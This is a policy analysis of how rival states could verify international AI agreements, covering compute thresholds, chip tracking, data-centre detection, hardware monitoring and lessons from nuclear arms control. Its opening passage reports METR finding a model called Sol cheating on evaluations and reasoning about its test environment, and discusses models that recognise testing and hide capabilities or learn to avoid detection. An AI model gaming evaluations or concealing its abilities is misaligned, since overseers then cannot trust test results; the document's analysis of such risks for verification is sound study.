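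METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also had access to the raw record of the model's reasoning and to a version of Sol without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI told it about internal incidents. Inspectors from a rival state would be unlikely to get as much access. Despite METR's access, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

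A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then in principle behave differently, and a dishonest government could train it to do so. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, but this does not show that Sol was hiding any ability, and the cheating METR found would have raised Sol's score if METR had not penalised the cheating.

METR is mainly concerned about later models. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring. If testers saw much less misbehaviour in a later model, the model might be better behaved or might have learned to avoid detection, and METR says ordinary testing before release cannot determine which. Inspectors looking for a hidden capability would have a similar problem, since a low score could mean a weak model or one that was holding back.

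### Training compute as a decaying proxy

Training compute avoids these problems, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. A limit on it would be a good substitute for a limit on capability if the same amount of compute always produced the same result. But better algorithms let developers do more with less. If a result needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it needs

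10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ FLOP.

If efficiency triples every year, the compute requirement falls from 10²⁶ to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ (10²⁶ ÷ 9) after two years. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, the requirement falls to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 36). For comparison, Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year.

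| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (ImageNet, 2012–2021) | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The threefold and sixfold rates are assumptions chosen to show a range, not measurements of progress in 2026. The ImageNet rate was measured, but only on a single task that has little in common with what frontier models do now. Efficiency can improve faster for some abilities than for others, and companies keep their best methods secret, so outsiders can't measure the current rate with much confidence.

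That uncertainty grows quickly. The threefold and sixfold assumptions give answers that differ by a factor of four after two years and a factor of 32 after five. A government that assumed the slower rate would be watching for training runs far larger than a rival needed.

The limit could fall over time to keep up. But Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A limit that began at 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about half of GPT-4's compute after two years at the threefold rate, or about a seventh at the sixfold rate. It would then cover many more companies, whose training runs would be smaller and easier to hide. If the limit stayed at 10²⁶, a state with only a tenth of that compute could match the original result after about 25 months at the threefold rate, or 15 months at the sixfold rate.

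A fixed compute limit would slow the leading states' progress but not stop it. After two years, a developer that obeyed the limit could train a model that would have required nine or 36 times as much compute when the limit was set. A rival that was content with the balance of power on the day of signing might not be content by then.

Developers can also use less compute by training on the outputs of someone else's model. Dodge and Hochberg think that DeepSeek almost certainly trained R1 this way using Western models, though they offer no direct evidence. The practice would make the compute in a developer's own training run a poor guide to the model's capability.

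### Extra computation at the time of use

A finished model can also do more if its owner spends more on running it. Suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a computer can check whether the answer works. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The owner has raised the success rate from 10 to 88 per cent without more training. The gain would be smaller if the model kept making the same mistake, or if people had to check each answer by hand. Reasoning models instead use extra computation to work through a problem at greater length before they answer. Astra's standard scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the same training, which shows that this extra computation can matter as much as a better model, though its effect is not always in the expected direction.

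Daley concludes that reasoning models can gain new capabilities without a new training run. A record of training compute would not show these gains, but a count of chips would reflect some of them, because reasoning for longer and running many copies at once both require hardware.

This partly changes Lamberth and Scharre's 2023 point that running a model generally takes much less compute than training it, so controlling chips is far less effective once the model exists. That is still true of a single short answer. But a state that stole a frontier model and had few chips could not run it at the scale its original owner could. Its chips would then be a better guide to what it could do with the model than any record of training compute.

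### Does counting misunderstand AI?

Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole idea of limiting AI as governments once limited missiles. They call it a "category error" to apply the logic of counting and capping to a general-purpose technology. The same model, they write, can draft a legal document in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and a protein design in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. States compete for computing time, weights, engineers and electricity, none of which Dodge and Hochberg think inspections or ceilings can control. (A note says that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument, which the authors edited.)

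The capability of a finished AI model is hard to verify. Inspectors who counted models would learn almost nothing about what the owners could do with them, and no inspection could establish that a model would only ever write legal documents. These problems don't apply to the main proposals, which would count chips or limit training compute instead.

Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy also depends on physical inputs. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they should be able to track at least some of them for an agreement with China. But the United States can order its own companies not to sell, whereas it would need China's permission to count chips in Chinese data centres. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat, so they prefer a policy that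 doesn't need its cooperation.

They also concede that the present controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Smuggled chips would weaken an agreement too, because they might not appear in anyone's declaration. Lamberth and Scharre are less worried about small leaks, since training a leading model takes a great many chips. But as efficiency improves, developers will need fewer.

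States have limited particular uses of general-purpose technologies before. Lamberth and Scharre cite treaties from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries that restricted poison gas, submarines and aerial bombing without trying to control chemistry or engines. Some of these rules collapsed in war. Submarines were required to surface to warn merchant ships, which left them vulnerable even to lightly armed ones. The rules failed for that reason, and not because governments could not define a submarine. A technology's general usefulness does not rule out limits on it, but a workable limit still needs something that governments can define and observe.

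Daley thinks that large training runs still qualify. They need chips, power and coordination, and they leave evidence before the model is finished, which would give a rival some time to react. This answers Dodge and Hochberg only for the largest runs, and only while frontier training remains so demanding. It doesn't cover a model that already exists, or one that a developer could train on a much smaller cluster after a few years of progress. Daley accepts this, calls training compute a warning sign rather than a measure of capability, and expects governments would have to keep changing what they monitor.

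## What about AI development could be verified?

Governments could check narrow claims about how a rival develops AI, though they have no direct way to verify what the rival's models can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, examines three claims a state might make: that it has declared all its AI chips, that the declared chips are not running a prohibited training job, and that it ran a reported capability test on the real model. Scher and Thiergart chose these claims to show the range of possible methods, not because they would make the best treaty. They assume that the state under inspection might spend billions of dollars evading the checks, and that governments want an agreement badly enough to let inspectors in.

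### The hardware behind a large training run

Suppose that an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Suppose also that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The smallest banned run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. (A chip-day is one chip working for one day.) A developer could use many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer:

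| Chips | Time needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 2,900 days (about eight years) | 1.4 megawatts |

The speed and power figures are round-number assumptions, and the table ignores any loss of efficiency in larger groups of chips. It shows that a developer can make the site ten times smaller by taking ten times as long. Eight years is too long to be useful, but better algorithms would shorten it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a run started two years later on 1,000 chips could match the original result in about 320 days.

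### Where are the chips?

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think production is concentrated enough for inspectors to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

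The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Public information links 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for.

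That is 100 times the number needed for the 290-day run. To rule out a single hidden group of 10,000 chips by counting alone, inspectors would have to account for about 99.95 per cent of the world's stock. Governments could get a more accurate count than Epoch's by ordering companies to hand over their sales records, but it would have to be far more accurate.

Sales records also have gaps, because many chips pass through distributors and small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. Their subject is American export controls, but they think the same methods could support international agreements. They rate document checks as having low effectiveness, because a careful smuggler can forge papers or use a shell company.

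#### Detection from outside

A government can use satellites to look for data centres in another country without that country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

The difference is mostly due to cooling. A 10-megawatt site can fit 10,000 chips into a building of about 2,000 square metres, with large cooling towers beside it. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the site would stand out. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. An entire 0.1-megawatt site fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

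In the worked example, a satellite should therefore find the 140-megawatt site fairly easily, but the 14-megawatt site is only just above the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten's own figures imply about 1 kilowatt per chip instead of 1.4, which would put the smaller site right at the limit. If the developer split the 10,000 chips among several buildings, each building would fall below the limit. Training across sites is less efficient, but developers are getting better at it.

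The 10-megawatt limit comes from one study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the study did not test sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

Inspectors could also check electricity records, because most buildings use less power at night, whereas a data centre's demand hardly changes. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. An unexplained 14-megawatt load would therefore justify a visit, but it wouldn't show that anyone was training AI. Foreign inspectors would also need the local electricity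 company to share its records.

#### Checks on declared chips

Inspectors who visit a data centre can compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records. They also need to check that the machines work. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put non-working replicas with copied labels in place of servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing the equipment and examining the labels for tampering. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, so they suggest that inspectors give staff unpredictable instructions during the call.

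Instead of visiting data centres, inspectors could ask the owner to send in particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. (Rivals would presumably want a neutral office.) If 10,000 of a state's 100,000 declared chips were missing, a random request for 30 chips would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1,000 were missing, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. The requests shouldn't disrupt much work, because data centres already replace faulty chips. One American centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its chips a year.

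A chip can also help to prove its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies using a secret key stored in its hardware, a process called attestation. The server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method depends on the key staying secret, and it can't locate a chip that is in a warehouse or disconnected from the network. If a declared chip didn't reply, that would still be a reason to inspect.

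None of these checks can find a chip that was never declared. Someone who built, supplied or worked at a secret site might report it, and Scher and Thiergart propose offering such people protection, including asylum. The two also suggest checking what the relevant experts are working on, since only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to help develop frontier AI or design and make the chips. But a small site needs fewer people, so fewer might report it.

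### What are the known chips doing?

Training a model and running a finished one both use basic arithmetic, so inspectors cannot tell which a chip is doing by looking at it. They can be certain only that a chip without power is doing neither. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest first ruling out equipment that could not contribute to a large training run, then asking the operator to account for the rest.

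This is called compute accounting. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days available each year, and the banned run in the example takes about 8 per cent of them. If inspectors can confirm that more than 92 per cent of the chip-days went to permitted uses, too few are left for the banned run. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge for it. These records are a good start, but they are the companies' own claims and don't cover computers that a developer owns and runs itself.

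The declared and actual amounts of computation may differ even if the operator is honest. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may involve 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would have to work out whether the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations were repetition or something else.

#### Repeating part of the work

A developer normally saves copies of a model at intervals during training. It could also log the data and settings it used between one copy and the next. Inspectors could pick a few of these intervals, repeat the training from the saved copy, and check whether the result matched the next one. They would do this in a secure facility that both sides trusted, which would report only whether the results matched.

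Repeating a small sample can be enough. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the operator hid the banned run by falsifying the records for 8 per cent of the year's chip time, and each record covered the same amount of time, inspectors who sampled 40 records would have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false one. They would catch the operator only if repeating the work exposed the false record. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so inspectors must allow small mismatches, which a dishonest operator might exploit. Newer software can make some AI calculations exactly repeatable.

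#### Recognising or preventing training

Inspectors could classify computing jobs without seeing any code, by using power use, network traffic and other outward signs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in those tests had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who did. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors see the code briefly while they measure an approved job. Afterwards, the inspectors would only need to watch for departures from the job's usual pattern.

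Classification also works only on monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so governments could be highly confident only if they monitored almost every relevant cluster.

Inspectors could make a banned training run impractical instead of trying to recognise it. In large training runs, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a few dozen to a few hundred chips can run a finished model and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. At the speed assumed above, a single group would take about 62 years to complete the banned run.

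Ordinary networking equipment could impose the limit, and inspectors and cameras could check that nobody changed the cables. But the limit might also prevent permitted uses that involve images or video, and it would become less effective as developers learned to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

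#### Monitoring devices and features inside chips

A separate device could record the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one that would sit on every cable to the outside world. It would calculate a hash, a short string of characters, for each batch of data. Changing the data almost always changes the hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from it.

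Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. If inspectors later questioned a batch, the operator would send it to a secure facility, which would recalculate the hash. A match would show that the operator had not altered the record. Optical splitters, which copy the light passing through a fibre, would let each side check the device's work without interfering with it, so the two sides would not have to trust the same processor.

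The device would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it wouldn't stop the work. Cankaya and colleagues also acknowledge that an operator could hide some information in a model's ordinary answers. They consider this the main unsolved problem. The cluster would still need guards and cameras to make sure no other connection existed.

The most direct evidence would come from the AI chips. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track how many operations it performs. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the software that controls the chip can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary. A more secure design would put a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that disabled the chip if anyone tampered with it. That processor could count the AI chip's operations, limit which other chips it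 communicated with, or save samples of its memory to compare with the operator's log.

Inspectors can also interview several employees separately and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. An engineer usually knows whether the job in the log is the one the team was working on.

### Was the test run on the real model?

A state that wanted to appear less capable could test an old or deliberately weakened model and report the result as its best. Inspectors could detect this by comparing a hash of the tested model's weights and code with a hash of the version people use. If the hashes match, the models are the same. Inspectors could also repeat the last part of the training run and check that it produces the same weights.

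The test also has to keep the developer's weights secret from the tester, and the tester's questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train a model on them. Code that both sides had approved could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the computer's owner cannot look into. The environment would then sign the hash with the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem mostly solved in principle, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a powerful state.

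Frontier models also run on many chips at once, but the H100's protected mode works on only one, according to Ansari and to Scher and Thiergart. According to a source that Ansari cites, Nvidia suggested that its next generation would support the mode across several chips.

Honest developers can also fail a strict comparison, because they often change a model between outside testing and release. A secure log of every change could show whether the released model was a slightly modified version of the tested one or something quite different. The two governments would have to agree on how much change would require a new test.

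If these tools weren't ready, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff during the test. For a publicly available model, they could instead repeat the test and check whether the results were similar, but this would not work for a model that a government kept for its own use.

Sales records, satellites and electricity meters help to show whether a state might have an undeclared model, though they can't identify the model being tested. If a state cannot account for 10,000 chips, inspectors learn little about what it could have trained in secret by testing its declared model, even if the test is authentic. A whistleblower might be the only person outside the project's leadership who could reveal that a better model exists.

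### How independent methods cover each other's gaps

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends six largely independent layers of verification, of which three use technology and three rely on people.

| Layer | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A log of what each chip did | Existing chips may be insecure, and one side may distrust the supplier |
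| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with re-running | A check that the declared work is real and adds up | Probably needs a secure facility that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of secret sites or false records | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
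| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted communications | Other countries may be unable to check it |

If an operator used 10,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for the banned run and tampered with their logs, the network taps might still show traffic that doesn't match the declared jobs. If the operator disguised that traffic too, the data centre's power use might be inconsistent with its records. The engineers doing the work would also know about the run.

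If three independent methods each had, for illustration, a 50 per cent chance of catching the operator, the chance that all three would miss would be 12.5 per cent. Methods that share a weakness don't provide this protection. A tap or a power meter works only where someone has installed it, so if the 10,000 chips are in an undeclared building, every such device could miss them for the same reason. Inspectors would then have to rely mainly on production records, satellites and people.

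Baker and colleagues think any one layer could verify compliance by itself once it is fully developed. But they say determined states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews need much less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. People in the United States and China would face very different risks if they spoke to foreign inspectors.

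Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they covered the supervision of known facilities more than the search for hidden ones. They expect that search to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing. A government could therefore monitor every declared data centre well and still miss the violation it was most worried about, if it happened at a hidden facility.

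### What is ready in 2026

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms according to how close they are to use. This table combines some of those ratings with the other studies from 2026:

| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Analysis of trade data, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, on-site inspections |
| Possible within about a year for export controls | Random chip returns, location checks by signal delay |
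| Simulated in software | The device for fingerprinting a cluster's traffic |
| Needs research | Secure counting of operations on chips, proof of training from logs, attestation for large training runs |
| Speculative | Cryptographic keys that let several governments approve a training run jointly |

The methods that an agreement between rivals would need most are the least developed. For example, Belfield's joint approval keys have no prototype.

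Whether a method is ready also depends on who is trying to defeat it. Avellar and Grunewald think location checks could be in use within about a year. Developers have shown that a basic version works on H100 chips, and Nvidia is building its own. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Scher and Thiergart, however, estimated two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, which an imperfect check can do. Scher and Thiergart want a check that still works when a government has the chips in its own laboratories and tries to extract their keys.

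The traffic-fingerprinting device is at an earlier stage, and nobody has built one yet. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. The researchers point to existing equipment that processes traffic at such speeds, and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Once the device was built, specialists would need to try to defeat it.

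Building new features into AI chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use, or five and a half to eight years in total. In that time, chip production might spread to more companies and countries, making it harder to ensure that every chip had the features. Adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips could be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimated one to two years for development and a year for production and installation, for a version that only reported the chip's location. Inspectors would still have to find the chips first.

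Ansari argues that governments should not wait for tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors use seals that reveal tampering without preventing it, and AI inspectors could adopt the same standard. This is sensible where inspectors return often, but less reassuring if a state could finish a banned training run between visits. With 100,000 chips, the run in the example would take only 29 days.

If governments needed an agreement soon, they could make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors who read the code on a cluster wouldn't need a classifier to infer what the cluster is doing, although they would also see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Scher and Thiergart believe that with enough political will, governments could verify many agreements this way even at short notice.

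### What no method would establish

If every method worked, a government would know where its rival's chips were, roughly how much computing went into the declared model, and what that model scored on an agreed test. Repeating part of the training run would confirm how the developer made the model, and matching hashes would confirm which model took the test. But the score would still be only a lower bound on what the model could do. Scher and Thiergart suggest that testers could get closer to the true limit if the developer let them adjust the model's weights or study its internal calculations, which requires much more access than asking it questions.

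Intelligence agencies might notice a more capable model from its effects, such as rapid automation in the rival's economy. But Scher and Thiergart warn that two of the most important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect from outside. They also say that effective evaluations would need proof that testers have brought out a model's full capability, and that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI.

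## Would rivals accept the monitoring, and would it reassure them?

A government may refuse an inspection even when the method works. Studies of AI verification often leave this problem out. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. An agreement between a joint programme and a rival would probably require inspections on both sides, so each would have to decide how much to show the other.

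### The transparency-security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains such refusals with a model of two states. The first could secretly arm, and the second wants to be sure it isn't. An agreement would save both the cost of an arms race, but the monitoring has to be good enough that the first state wouldn't gain by cheating. It also has to reveal so little that the second wouldn't gain by breaking the agreement and using what it had learned to attack or to arm more effectively.

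Monitoring has to give each state enough access to catch cheating without exposing the other's secrets. If no level of access does both, the two states can't agree, even though both would be better off without an arms race. Where satellites and spies are enough to catch cheating, this problem doesn't arise, because the agreement reveals nothing the other side wasn't already collecting.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely allow full access. A commitment problem can prevent agreement because the inspecting state cannot bind itself not to exploit what else it sees. The result assumes that enough access will always expose cheating, which is reasonable for missiles but doubtful for a copied AI model.

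An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off might affect a data centre. Suppose that a state would gain 60 by cheating if nobody noticed and lose 40 if it were caught. It would then expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection were above 60 per cent. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 30 to the monitoring state, which will break the agreement if the secrets it learns are worth more than 30.

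| Access | Chance of catching a banned run | Value of secrets if the site serves only companies | Value of secrets if it also serves the armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Power meters as well | 40% | 5 | 15 |
| Repeating a sample of the work as well | 75% | 20 | 45 |
| Reading all the code as well | 95% | 50 | 90 |

For the commercial site, the two states could agree on repeating a sample of the work. For the shared site, no level of access in the table meets both requirements. According to Daley, inspectors checking a training run at such a site might learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are, which buildings support national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

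Real measurements also suggest that the least intrusive checks are weak. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much computation an operator could hide from an inspector who saw only a machine's power use. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, so the readings ruled out almost nothing. An operator who matched the energy use of the declared work could hide at least 41 per cent. The figure fell as low as 5.9 per cent when the inspector had much more access and could repeat the declared work under the same conditions. The banned run in the previous section's example needed about 8 per cent of a year's capacity on 100,000 chips. If the same percentages applied there, an inspector with only power readings would easily miss the run, while one with the most access could only just rule it out.

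A state could move its military work to another building and open only the commercial one to inspectors. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran left a similar gap, giving inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. This was tolerable because Iran couldn't make a bomb without material from the kinds of plant that inspectors watched. A military data centre with enough chips could carry out the whole banned run by itself, so leaving it uninspected would be much riskier.

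### How states have handled the trade-off

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons was also in charge of his personal security. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had something to hide.

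The forum post *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession* states its argument in its title. The condition of no significant risks matters because the inspections in Iraq carried serious risks that Washington largely failed to recognise. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Inspectors would then not need to guess at a government's motives, but a government with legitimate secrets might not sign.

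States may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in places where spies could watch. They never agreed limits on air or land forces, which would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. A partner in a joint AI programme might similarly want to hide a half-empty data centre from inspectors and from its own allies.

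The INF negotiations show that the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets can become less severe. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. They replaced it with narrower inspections and the scanning of missiles leaving the Votkinsk plant. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments came to think the inspections were safe enough, although the missiles hadn't changed.

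A change of leader may have helped. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. States that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 seems to fit this pattern.

The arms races studied by Coe and Vaynman account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The agreements that succeeded fairly consistently relied on outside observation or carefully limited what inspectors could see.

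### Why better analysis may not help

Daley argues that AI could make the trade-off worse, because the same analysis that detects a banned training run can extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Suppose a data centre reports only how much chip time it uses each day. An analyst with a capable model could compare those totals with power use, satellite images, job advertisements and published research. The comparison might reveal when a laboratory starts its main experiments, or how often a country's machines break down. The owner also has to consider what an analyst with a better model might find in the same data ten years later.

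A worried government would then hand over less data, so the other side would be less sure that it was complying. Politicians who opposed the agreement could use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would increase the original fear of spying. In the earlier example, better analysis might raise the chance of detection with power meters from 40 to 65 per cent, which would be high enough. But if the same analysis also raised the value of the secrets at the shared site from 15 to 35, there would still be no agreement.

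Any answer is a prediction, because no AI agreement yet exists in which to observe how rivals respond to monitoring. The answer also depends on where the data comes from. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* points out that agreements become easier when a state can see more from outside, because the other side doesn't have to grant extra access. Spy satellites, for example, helped make SALT I possible. If AI became much better at finding data centres in satellite images, it could reduce the need for inspections. Better concealment tools would have the opposite effect.

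### Separating the proof from the secrets

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to learn the answer to an agreed question, such as whether any training run exceeded the limit, without seeing the surrounding information. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before using a method, both sides would test how much information it leaked when someone repeated the same question many times or combined the answers with other data. They would also limit how long anyone could keep the records.

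Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He cautions that this does not show the approach would work for a whole agreement against a state adversary. An agreement also can't stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

Nuclear scientists have worked on the same problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) sets three goals for a warhead test: to expose fakes, confirm genuine warheads and avoid collecting sensitive information about them. In one method, inspectors compare each warhead with a "golden copy" they have already authenticated. An information barrier shows them the result but hides the detailed measurements. Comparing the hashes of a tested model and a released one works in much the same way. But there is no golden copy of a lawful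 training run, because laboratories keep changing how they train.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design that would analyse a data centre's records inside a closed facility and release only a statement in a format both sides had approved. The inspecting state would rely on the facility for an accurate statement, and the inspected state would rely on it to release nothing else. Different machines would repeat the calculations, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The design would eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. These proofs are reliable only if their assumptions hold, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines gaps in the assumptions behind cryptographic audits of AI models.

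### How much inspection is enough?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

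Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and five were secret tests. Three randomly chosen inspections would have about a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have about a 55 per cent chance. Scientists could calculate those odds, but whether they were high enough depended on how much harm a few secret tests would do, how serious the consequences of getting caught would be, and how much spying a government would tolerate. The treaty signed later that year allowed underground tests, a ban on which would have needed the most intrusive inspections.

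Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians can use technical doubts. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew exactly how well this would work or whether digging the cavity would give the test away. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a state might get away with it, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

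Governments would face similar arguments over a limit on training compute. They would have to decide what size of secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. They would also need a rule for adding up computation done at several sites. Daley wants experts to test claims about evasion using agreed assumptions, disclosed funding and independent replication. A panel that both sides trusted could examine the more sensitive methods and publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. This would help governments distinguish serious weaknesses from excuses, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

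Rivals can build a shared technical understanding before they agree on policy, as the Group of Scientific Experts did before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the treaty's verification system. That system now uses sensors around the world to detect earth tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces.

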